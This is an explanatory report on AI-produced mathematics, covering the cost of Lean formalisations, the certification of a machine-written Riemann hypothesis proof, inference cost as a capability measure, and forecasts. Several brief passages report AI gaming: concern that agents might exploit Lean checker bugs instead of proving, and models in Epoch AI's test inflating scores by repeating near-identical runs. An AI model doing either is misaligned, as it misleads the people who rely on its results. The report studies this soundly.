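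A second measure is a list of 100 well-known theorems. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk has kept it for about 20 years, recording which theorems people have formalised. Fermat's Last Theorem was the last to be formalised, so the list is now complete and can't measure further progress. It also gave every theorem the same weight, from the irrationality of the square root of 2 to Fermat's Last Theorem. All 100 already had proofs that mathematicians accepted.

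The de Bruijn factor is the size of a formal proof divided by the size of the informal original. Wiedijk compressed both texts to remove repetition and found factors of about four for early formalisations. A cruder measure, lines of Lean per page of prose, is easy to calculate for recent projects.

| Project | Lines of Lean | Pages of prose | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks Project | 16 million | 7,500 | 2,100 |
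| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 15,000 | 2,900 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 129 (Wiles's paper) | 100,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | Over 250,000 (unpublished AI-assisted draft) | Under 70 |

At 40 lines per page, the first two formalisations are roughly 50 and 70 times as long as their originals. For the other two, the ratio depends heavily on what counts as the original. Wiles's 129 pages rely on thousands of pages of earlier work, and the Lean version had to include proofs of that work too. The Riemann proof has a low ratio only because its prose draft is very long.

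The ratio also depends on how much a formal proof assumes without proof. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues formalised OpenAI's unit-distance disproof in 14,831 lines, while Aleph Prover's version has about 33,000. Both assume the same two earlier theorems. The 1.2-million-line version mentioned earlier is about 80 times as long as the shortest, perhaps because it proves more of the background.

### Seven papers for $13,681

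Soltani Moakhar and colleagues have published the most detailed costs for formalising research papers. They used Theo, a set of Claude agents with a coordinator that can send work back to an earlier stage. They also ran it on PutnamBench. Theo starts with a paper's definitions, because Mathlib often lacks them and a mistake in a definition would invalidate everything that depends on it.

Theo tests a new definition by listing well-known facts about the concept and trying to prove them in Lean. If it can't, the definition is probably wrong or awkward. Theo then writes the main theorem in Lean, and one agent translates it back into English without seeing the original English statement. Other agents compare the two English versions for missing or extra assumptions.

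To prove the theorem, Theo breaks it into lemmas. It checks that the lemmas would imply the theorem before trying to prove them, which avoids spending money on useless lemmas. It may assume results that the paper cites from earlier work, but it must list each one as an axiom.

The researchers chose five papers from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and two from OpenAI. Theo formalised the main theorems of all seven.

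| Subject of the paper | Extra axioms | API-equivalent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Covers of set families | 1 | $688 |
| Direct-sum conjecture in communication complexity | 0 | $1,697 |
| Choosing a location by taking medians | 0 | $1,240 |
| Reconstructing data from damaged copies | 2 | $2,609 |
| Mixtures of two bell curves | 3 | $4,527 |
| Unit distances (OpenAI) | 2 | $2,481 |
| Cycle double covers of graphs (OpenAI) | 3 | $438 |

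The total is $13,681, or about $1,950 per paper. The team actually paid about $1,200 in subscription fees over six months, or roughly $170 per paper. Theo generated 50 million tokens but read back 14.7 billion from the cache. Cache traffic accounted for about 95% of the cost for the two OpenAI papers. Neither total includes the time of the experts who checked the statements and guided some of the work.

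The result for the first paper in the table is weaker than the others. Theo found a counterexample to one of the paper's lemmas, so the published proof of a key bound fails. Theo then assumed the bound as an axiom and proved the rest. The theorem may still be true, but the Lean code shows only that it follows from the bound. Finding the gap, which the conference's reviewers had missed, cost $688.

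The researchers picked the seven papers themselves, so the results don't give a success rate for research papers in general. Theo formalised only the main theorems, and for the paper on bell curves it left out the algorithm that was the paper's main contribution. Still, such work no longer needs a specialist team. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier model can use to formalise their own papers.

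### Fermat, finite simple groups and Navier–Stokes

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line proof of the theorem in 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of all the theorems still to be proved. Each theorem has a description in English so agents can find and reuse it.

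Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Before an agent worked on an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false ones early. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and includes 106 files adapted from earlier human projects.

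The agents produced about six billion output tokens with an unreleased model. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, that would cost $300,000, excluding input tokens. Theo's costs give a higher estimate. Counting all tokens, Theo spent about 8 cents per line of Lean on one OpenAI paper and 17 cents on the other. At those rates, 13 million lines would cost between $1 million and $2.2 million. Buzzard, who has a five-year, £1 million grant for his own formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, wonders whether Anthropic spent more.

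Individuals can carry out smaller projects. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

Axiom took on a larger project, formalising the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. At Theo's rates per line, that would cost $3.3 million to $7.2 million, or roughly $220 to $480 per page of the original proof.

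The work also revealed errors in the literature. Most were minor, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial error was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the error by taking a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

Astra spent 17 hours on the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof, but the cost depends on how many agents were working. An agent writing at the pace of those that found the proof would produce about 2.5 million tokens in 17 hours, at a cost of about $126. The formalisation would then have cost about $13,000 with 100 agents, or $1.3 million with 10,000.

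### Certifying the Riemann proof

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 175,187 files of Lean, without a paper. Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any machine-written Lean proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not an altered version?
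4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

The first question was easy to answer because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented a formal statement of it well before the proof existed, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. In Mathlib's definition, which Sutherland reproduces, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2. Two further conditions exclude the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point s = 1, where the true zeta function has no finite value.

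Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. To answer the third question, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. Sutherland found that the copy of Mathlib behind the proof was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

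Whether proof checkers can be trusted became a more pressing question during 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one do so unless asked to. The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further with con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

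Lean's kernel accepted every file, and several independent checkers accepted the whole proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. On 21 November, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that some slower runs were still running a day later, but no check had rejected the proof.

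The certificate also covers Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, the relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Mathematicians often use the same name for a claim about much broader families of L-functions.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state and uses definitions that experts had already vetted. Other statements, such as the Poincaré conjecture, are easier to get wrong. The conjecture is that a three-dimensional space is equivalent to a three-dimensional sphere if it is finite in extent, it has no edge, and every loop in it can shrink to a point. All three conditions are needed. Leaving out the first, for example, would make the statement false, because ordinary infinite space meets the other two but is not equivalent to a sphere.

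The version that h1 disproved, from the Formal Conjectures collection, lacked a hypothesis. Moalla and colleagues consider finding such misformalisations as important as finding new proofs. The collection's maintainers have since corrected most of the ones Moalla's team reported.

Buzzard gives a simpler example, in which somebody states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample for every exponent from 3 up. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but nobody can prove it because it is false.

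People can detect a false statement when every proof fails or someone finds a disproof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because its proof succeeds. For instance, if its hypotheses contradict each other, the statement applies to nothing and is easy to prove.

The Lean code may also prove a different result from the paper's main one. Of the 290 OpenAI papers from October that came with Lean code, Buzzard estimates that about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result of any paper that comes with Lean code.

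Reading the statement is a small job unless Mathlib lacks some of the definitions, which then have to be read too. For the finite simple groups, the definitions outside Mathlib take up about 5,600 lines. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem, needs over 10,000. If an expert checked 100 lines an hour and charged $100 an hour, checking the definitions for the finite simple groups would take 56 hours and cost $5,600. That is very little compared with the likely cost of the proof, yet Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system could prove it.

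### The work left for people

Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. According to Maier, Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude but decided not to publish it because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 100 years to read it. At $100 an hour for an eight-hour day, the reading would cost more than $20 million, probably more than the computing that produced the proof. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, which would reduce this cost, but simplifying it would also take work.

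Many mathematicians value the understanding they gain from formalising a proof more than the formal proof itself. Avigad and colleagues write that "a formal artifact is not worth much if nobody uses it", and they warn that a bad formalisation of existing results is worse than none. In their experience, writing a proof in Lean by hand is valuable partly because it leads people to better definitions and to connections with other fields. Buzzard is continuing his Fermat project for similar reasons. He promised his funders contributions to Mathlib and a document through which people can explore a modern proof. Anthropic's code follows an older proof and would not be accepted into Mathlib in its present form.

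In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes that he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards doing so as an appeal to authority. He does not consider that he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Others put more weight on the results. Thomas Hales, who proved Kepler's conjecture and led its formalisation, values the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization" (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). A formal proof provides that reliability even if nobody understands it. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), people working on Navier–Stokes have already used Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others could follow.

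People can also use a theorem before they understand its proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Volunteers have already combined his code with an existing formalisation to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers that is equivalent to the hypothesis.

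The value of a formal proof without an explanation depends on whether the theorem was in doubt. Hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so Avigad and colleagues think Anthropic's code for it probably has little lasting value. They see more value in the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes, because the written proof is mostly incomprehensible and the Lean version is what convinced people that the result is correct.

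## What does inference cost say about capability?

The inference cost of a proof reflects how much a system searched to find it. This cost works best as a measure of capability in mathematics, because a computer can check the result.

### The argument for cost

In principle, a very simple program could prove any theorem that has a proof in Lean by listing every possible text in order of length and running Lean on each until one passed. But there are far too many texts to check. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁶⁰ texts of just 20 tokens. A capable system tries promising arguments early, so the amount of search it needs is a much better measure of its capability than whether it could ever find a proof.

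*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this idea by dividing the expected cost of an attempt by its chance of success. Cheaper or more reliable attempts lower the figure. Because it is in dollars, it can be used to compare systems whose attempts are very different, and to compare machines with people.

The argument relies on four premises:

1. A cheap, reliable test can tell correct answers from wrong ones.
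2. More search keeps raising the chance of solving any given problem.
3. Repeated attempts differ enough to be worth paying for.
4. A system that is cheaper on some problems is cheaper on the others too.

Lean checks whether a proof is correct. Extra attempts help much less without such a check. Erol and colleagues had models answer each question three or four times and took the most common answer. This did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any of six benchmarks.

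More search does help on average. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models up to 10 million tokens per attempt on 12 FrontierMath problems, ten times the usual budget. Scores kept rising well past the usual limit, but each further gain costs more. Developers often plot such results with spending on a logarithmic scale, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that people misread these charts. A straight line means that equal gains in score require multiplying the budget by the same factor. If going from 20% to 40% takes ten times the original budget, reaching 60% takes a hundred times the original budget.

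The average can also rise while some problems are never solved. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro solves 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt. If it had a 0.4% chance on every problem, 1,000 attempts at each would solve 98% of them. If it always solved the same 0.4% of problems and never the rest, 1,000 attempts at each would still solve only 0.4%. Rybin thinks the second case is closer to the truth, but wants more experiments. Astra's results on Bloom's 68 conjectures also suggest this, since repeated attempts at a conjecture mostly had the same outcome.

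Attempts by the same model may also repeat the same mistake, according to Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a lecture by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then lower than the formula for independent attempts gives.

The premise that one ranking holds for all problems has the least support. METR (2026) points out that we would need to know only the cost if each new model cut the cost of every result by the same factor. But new models also solve tasks that earlier ones could hardly have solved at any price. McFadyen and colleagues found that the gains between generations came mainly from solving more tasks and doing so more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens.

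### Two systems on two budgets

Suppose that two systems attempt the same 100 problems under different spending caps, and solve these numbers:

| Cap per problem | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40 | 20 |
| $100 | 48 | 45 |
| $1,000 | 50 | 70 |

A team with $100,000 and 10,000 problems of this kind can spend $10 on each, and would solve about 4,000 with A or 2,000 with B. A team with the same money and only 100 problems can spend $1,000 on each, and would solve 50 with A or 70 with B.

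Comparing the systems at a fixed number of solved problems doesn't show which is more capable either. A needs a lower cap than B to solve 40, but nobody knows what it would cost A to solve 70, or whether it could. A is better at picking the easy problems out of a large collection and B makes better use of a long search, so neither is more capable in general.

Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, argues that single scores obscure such differences and proposes curves of performance against computing instead.

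### Objections and replies

A low cost may only reflect a low price per token, which companies set to make a profit or win customers. Rybin estimated that the reasoning behind the unit-distance disproof took at most two million tokens. Two million tokens cost $100 at $50 per million, but $540 at GPT-5.5 Pro's price of $270 per million. Comparing token counts avoids this problem when the model is the same. A fivefold difference in price matters little when costs differ by a factor of thousands, as they do between OpenAI's August results and its Navier–Stokes proof.

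Cost is undefined for a problem that a system has never solved, or infinite in Erol and colleagues' formula. But failed spending still gives a lower limit. Suppose every dollar has the same small chance of producing a solution, and a success costs C dollars on average. Then

```
chance of no success after spending S dollars = e^(−S/C)
```

If a system's average cost per success is C, the chance that it spends S dollars without a success is 5% when S is three times C. A system that has spent S dollars without a success therefore probably has a cost per success of at least S/3. Four of the models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none of the 68 conjectures with a cap of $300 on each, or $20,400 in total. A model that spent the full amount probably has a cost per success above $6,800. Astra's was roughly $10,000 in the same test, so these failures alone don't prove that the other models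 were worse.

Another objection is that companies may announce only the problems that turned out to be cheap to solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that people could reasonably suspect this of earlier results. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. That is a good reply about what AI can solve, but it doesn't address the cost of the proof, which Anthropic has not published.

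The bill also leaves out human guidance. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of the final advances runs from 6 October to 16 November. Six weeks of full-time work would cost about $29,000 at $120 an hour, the rate Ord's comparison uses for a software engineer, but that figure understates the value of the guidance if few other people could have given it.

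Earlier human research is just as hard to price. In *OpenAI is turning math into a pay-to-win game*, Cutts (2026) reports that a mathematician posted a closely related result hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and implied that the company may have built on his work. Running the same model with and without a particular hint would at least show how much computation the hint saves.

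The hardest objection to answer is that a low price on problems within reach of known techniques may be weak evidence of ability on problems that need a new theory. Lean can check each lemma, but not whether a new definition will be useful. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI early in 2026 that models had not yet solved problems that require creativity. The Riemann proof has since weakened that point, because Alpöge credits Claude with a step that he expects to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

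Litt saw no sharp line between applying a known technique and inventing one, since a new technique may be a combination of a hundred old ones. If he is right, machines could develop new theory, but it would be expensive, and the $10 results on integer sequences don't show how much it would cost.

### Tokens, operations, hours and energy

| Unit | When it is better than dollars | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
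| Tokens | Comparing harnesses that use the same model, or results from before and after a price change | A token takes more computing in a large model than in a small one |
| Arithmetic operations | Comparing models from different companies, or tracking efficiency over years | Developers of closed models rarely disclose them |
| Hours on the clock | Deciding whether a result will arrive in time | They hide how many agents ran at once (thousands for Navier–Stokes) |
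| Energy | Planning power supplies or estimating emissions | It depends on the chips and the data centre as well as the system |

Cost in dollars is the best measure for deciding what to buy, because it can include everything needed to produce a result. METR recommends counting all of these expenses, including the cost of running experiments as well as inference or human time.

Another possible unit is hours of human work, which METR uses for its time horizons. Litt doubts that these hours measure difficulty well. He expects professional mathematicians would take longer than the best students on many olympiad problems, partly because they lack the motivation of a contest.

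Inference cost leaves out training, whatever the unit. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. A model with a high inference cost may therefore have taken relatively little compute to train.

### What the same work costs people

A high cost can reflect a large task rather than a weak system. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* models human cost as the hourly wage times the hours a task takes. The author expects AI cost to rise roughly in proportion to those hours on short tasks, then much faster as tasks approach the limit of what a model can do. Navier–Stokes may have cost more than a $200 result partly because it was a much larger task.

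METR allows for this by dividing the human cost of a result by the machine cost of the same result. The ratio is the same for every task only if the human and machine cost curves differ by a constant factor. But METR describes a different pattern, in which agents do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones.

The salary cost of a strong paper depends mostly on how long it takes. One First Proof question took two mathematicians four to five months, and Litt says solving a problem usually means staying with it for months. If a strong paper takes the equivalent of six months to a year of one person's full-time work, or about 1,000 to 2,000 hours, it costs $120,000 to $240,000 at $120 an hour. Buzzard's grant for formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, at £200,000 a year, is of the same order of magnitude. Many academic mathematicians earn less than software engineers, so the lower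 end is more likely.

That estimate leaves out failed projects, as do many cost figures for machines. Contributors to FrontierMath: Open Problems guess that an even chance of solving the hardest of the problems would take ten years of full-time work, or $2.4 million at the same rate. Since half of such attempts would fail, the cost per success is $4.8 million, not far below the $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

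Erol and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that a qualified expert almost always answers correctly, which is reasonable for benchmark questions but not for open problems. Until November 2026, the cost of proving the Riemann hypothesis was undefined for both people and machines.

ChatGPT solved that First Proof question for $11. If the two mathematicians each spent half their working time on it, their work cost about $86,000, nearly 8,000 times as much. But that money also paid for finding the question and working out what the answer should be, whereas ChatGPT received a precise question whose authors had already answered it.

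A paper also has to explain why a result matters and how it relates to earlier work, and its authors are responsible for its correctness. If a mathematician spends four weeks choosing a question, checking the machine's proof and writing the paper, that adds $19,200 to the $11. Having people do all the work would then cost only about 4.5 times as much as using the machine and the mathematician together.

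### Does cheap mathematics predict cheap progress elsewhere?

Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He reasons that the methods depend on having a test, not on anything special to mathematics, and that researchers can test whether a new way of training produces a better model. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, since the same process might soon enrich uranium to weapons grade.

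In October 2026, Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can make such discoveries. In Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, but had no internet access. They had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, but neither model had seen it.

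On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If scores vary at random around an average, the best of 20 runs is typically almost two standard deviations above it, even when the technique has no effect.

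A proof cannot pass Lean's check through this kind of luck, and running Lean is also much faster than running a training experiment. If one experiment takes 30 GPU-hours, 3,000 GPU-hours are enough for 100 experiments, whereas a prover such as Aleph can call Lean tens of thousands of times on one problem.

Epoch AI's result therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose claim is about things that one can "definitely" test. It does show that these two models, though strong at mathematics, were not yet comparably good at inventing training methods. The evidence covers one task, and Anthropic has released newer models since. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because Epoch AI picked SDPO, a human invention, after it had succeeded, and the comparison doesn't include human teams that spent as much and found nothing.

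GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 failed to match the SDPO paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper in training, so lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

AI has done better on research tasks with more precise tests. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a challenge to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, with each score averaged over 200 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly minor changes, such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of people using the older Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports fast progress across the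 abilities that matter for AI research.

Results are worse when the system has to judge for itself what is worth doing. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes an experiment by Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton University. An AI system based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of computing to write its own papers on the research questions of two papers by human researchers. Those researchers gave its work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments, but it settled on a hypothesis too early and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing unused, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

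Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning challenges in which agents had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. Outside AI research, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, suggest that benchmark scores look better than these results partly because benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, as Lean proofs are.

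## How have forecasts of machine mathematics fared?

In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, bet that by March 2030 AI models would be able to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. They would have to do so without detailed mathematical guidance, spending at most $100,000 on inference per paper. Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician, took the other side. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he expected AI to play a part in such a paper by then, but considered it "quite unlikely that it will be able to produce one on its own".

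Litt conceded a five-year bet in August 2026, less than a year and a half after it began. Many other forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred, though a few were about right and some expected faster progress.

### The terms of the bet

Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked $750. If p is the probability that Besiroglu wins, then

```
Besiroglu's expected gain = p × $750 − (1 − p) × $250
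```

This is zero when p is 25%, so Litt's offer made sense for him only if he thought the probability was lower than that.

Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. Litt would judge the outcome. Later clarifications added that the AI must do novel research, not just write something that could pass for it, and that the $100,000 is not adjusted for inflation. The AI would normally have to show that it could repeat the feat, but a single exceptional achievement, such as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would be enough.

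In the comments, Litt explained that $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs for a top mathematician to produce an *Annals* paper. He saw the bet as an imperfect stand-in for the broader question of whether the best models are better than top mathematicians at research. If the outcome was unclear, he intended to lean towards giving Besiroglu the win.

The price on Manifold is roughly the traders' probability that the answer will be yes. Besiroglu's market stood at 63% in October 2025, fell to 56% in December and was back at 63% in April 2026. Litt's view changed more. In a February 2026 statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he wrote "I now expect to lose this bet" and admitted that he had misjudged even existing models.

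The price was oddly low, at 63%, two months after the judge, who had himself bet on "no", said he expected to lose. One possible reason is that traders might have to wait until 2030 for their winnings. A trader who was 85% sure of a "yes" in April 2026 would expect to turn 63 units of play money into 85 in just under four years, a return of about 8% a year. Traders who could earn a higher return elsewhere had little reason to push the price up.

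### Did AI meet the terms?

Litt conceded in the week after OpenAI released its ten results of 1 August, which, together with other developments, changed his mind about the pace of progress. He did not think AI had met the terms yet. "It still has not happened," he told Be Giant, "but I expect it will happen very soon."

The table compares the terms with the August results and with the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

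| Condition | OpenAI's August results | Riemann hypothesis, November |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | The best-known results are in other fields | Yes |
| A paper of *Annals* quality | Not yet, in Litt's view | The result is more than good enough, but there is no paper |
| No detailed guidance | The model found the solutions, and people helped to write the papers | No, Levent Alpöge guided the work |
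| At most $100,000 per paper | About $200 per result, failures excluded | Unknown, but probably more |
| Repeatable | Ten results from an unknown number of attempts | One result |

The Riemann proof doesn't strictly qualify as the single exceptional achievement either, because the AI did not work autonomously. OpenAI's October release is a better match. Its results probably cost no more than several hundred dollars each, even with failures included. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that one of them concerns a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is number theory. Litt was to judge whether any of them is of *Annals* quality, but he had already conceded.

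Litt had also assumed that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. He now considers that "definitely not true", because the models' best work covers only a small part of what mathematicians do. In *The End of Mathematics* (Litt 2026), a talk from the week after he conceded, he adds that some autonomous results are "last mile" results, which finish off a problem after deep recent work by other people. A model could therefore meet every term of the bet without being better than top mathematicians at research in general, which is what the bet was meant to test.

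### The olympiad disagreement

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. Yudkowsky's own wording was looser, since he would have accepted evidence that the "technical capability" existed by the end of 2025.

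OpenAI announced a gold-level score on the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the conditions included two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. A rule posted on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* just before the contest required a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough problems. OpenAI's result appears to satisfy that rule.

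Yudkowsky did better, but by less than it might seem, because both men had thought an AI was unlikely to win gold. They measured the difference in bits. A forecaster who gives an outcome twice the probability a rival does gains one bit if it happens, so Yudkowsky gained log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. He stood to gain less because a result both men expected would have been weak evidence of who was the better forecaster.

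Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve "the single hardest problem" at one of the four olympiads, and none did under his rules. In 2025, the gold-level systems all missed problem 6, which was the hardest under those rules. The 2024 result was closer, because AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved. But under Christiano's rules, problem 3 was the hardest if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve problem 3. It also took far longer than the time limit. Its solution to problem 6 would have counted if the rules had included neither this exception nor a time limit.

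Some people had long expected a gold medal. In early 2022 one trader reported lowering the probability in Manifold's olympiad market from 58% to 40%, still well above Yudkowsky's figure. Another forecaster bet real money on a gold medal, as described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*.

### Forecasts about the Millennium problems

The best survey evidence comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, which collects forecasts every month from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave a 10% probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes came less than a year after the survey's publication.

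The experts' forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the experts put the probability by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Their forecasts were similar to the experts', so general forecasting skill did not help much.

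Metaculus, an online platform that combines many people's forecasts, had several questions on the same subject, and the answers were not very consistent. For *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters gave a combined probability of 58%. In November 2025, a smaller group of 61, asked when the next problem would be solved, gave a median date of September 2031 and less than a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028. The two groups answered at different times, but the news in between should have moved forecasts earlier.

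Markets with few traders were no more consistent. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put the chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029 at 31%. On the same day, Manifold's nearly identical *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put it at 55%, so a single probability from such a market is weak evidence.

Another market, Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, covered a wider range of problems, using the open ones on Wikipedia's list of conjectures as of 1 August 2025. The probability for "before 2027" was 18% in October 2025 and 29% in April 2026. In July 2026 Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is on the list. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the conjecture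 dated from 1939 and that others had verified the counterexample by the next morning.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding what happened, are clear. The most common score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. If f is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

```
Brier score = (f − o)²
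```

A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the $100,000 question resolves yes, the 56% in Besiroglu's market in December 2025 would score (0.56 − 1)² = 0.19, and a forecast of 25%, the highest probability consistent with Litt's odds, would score (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56.

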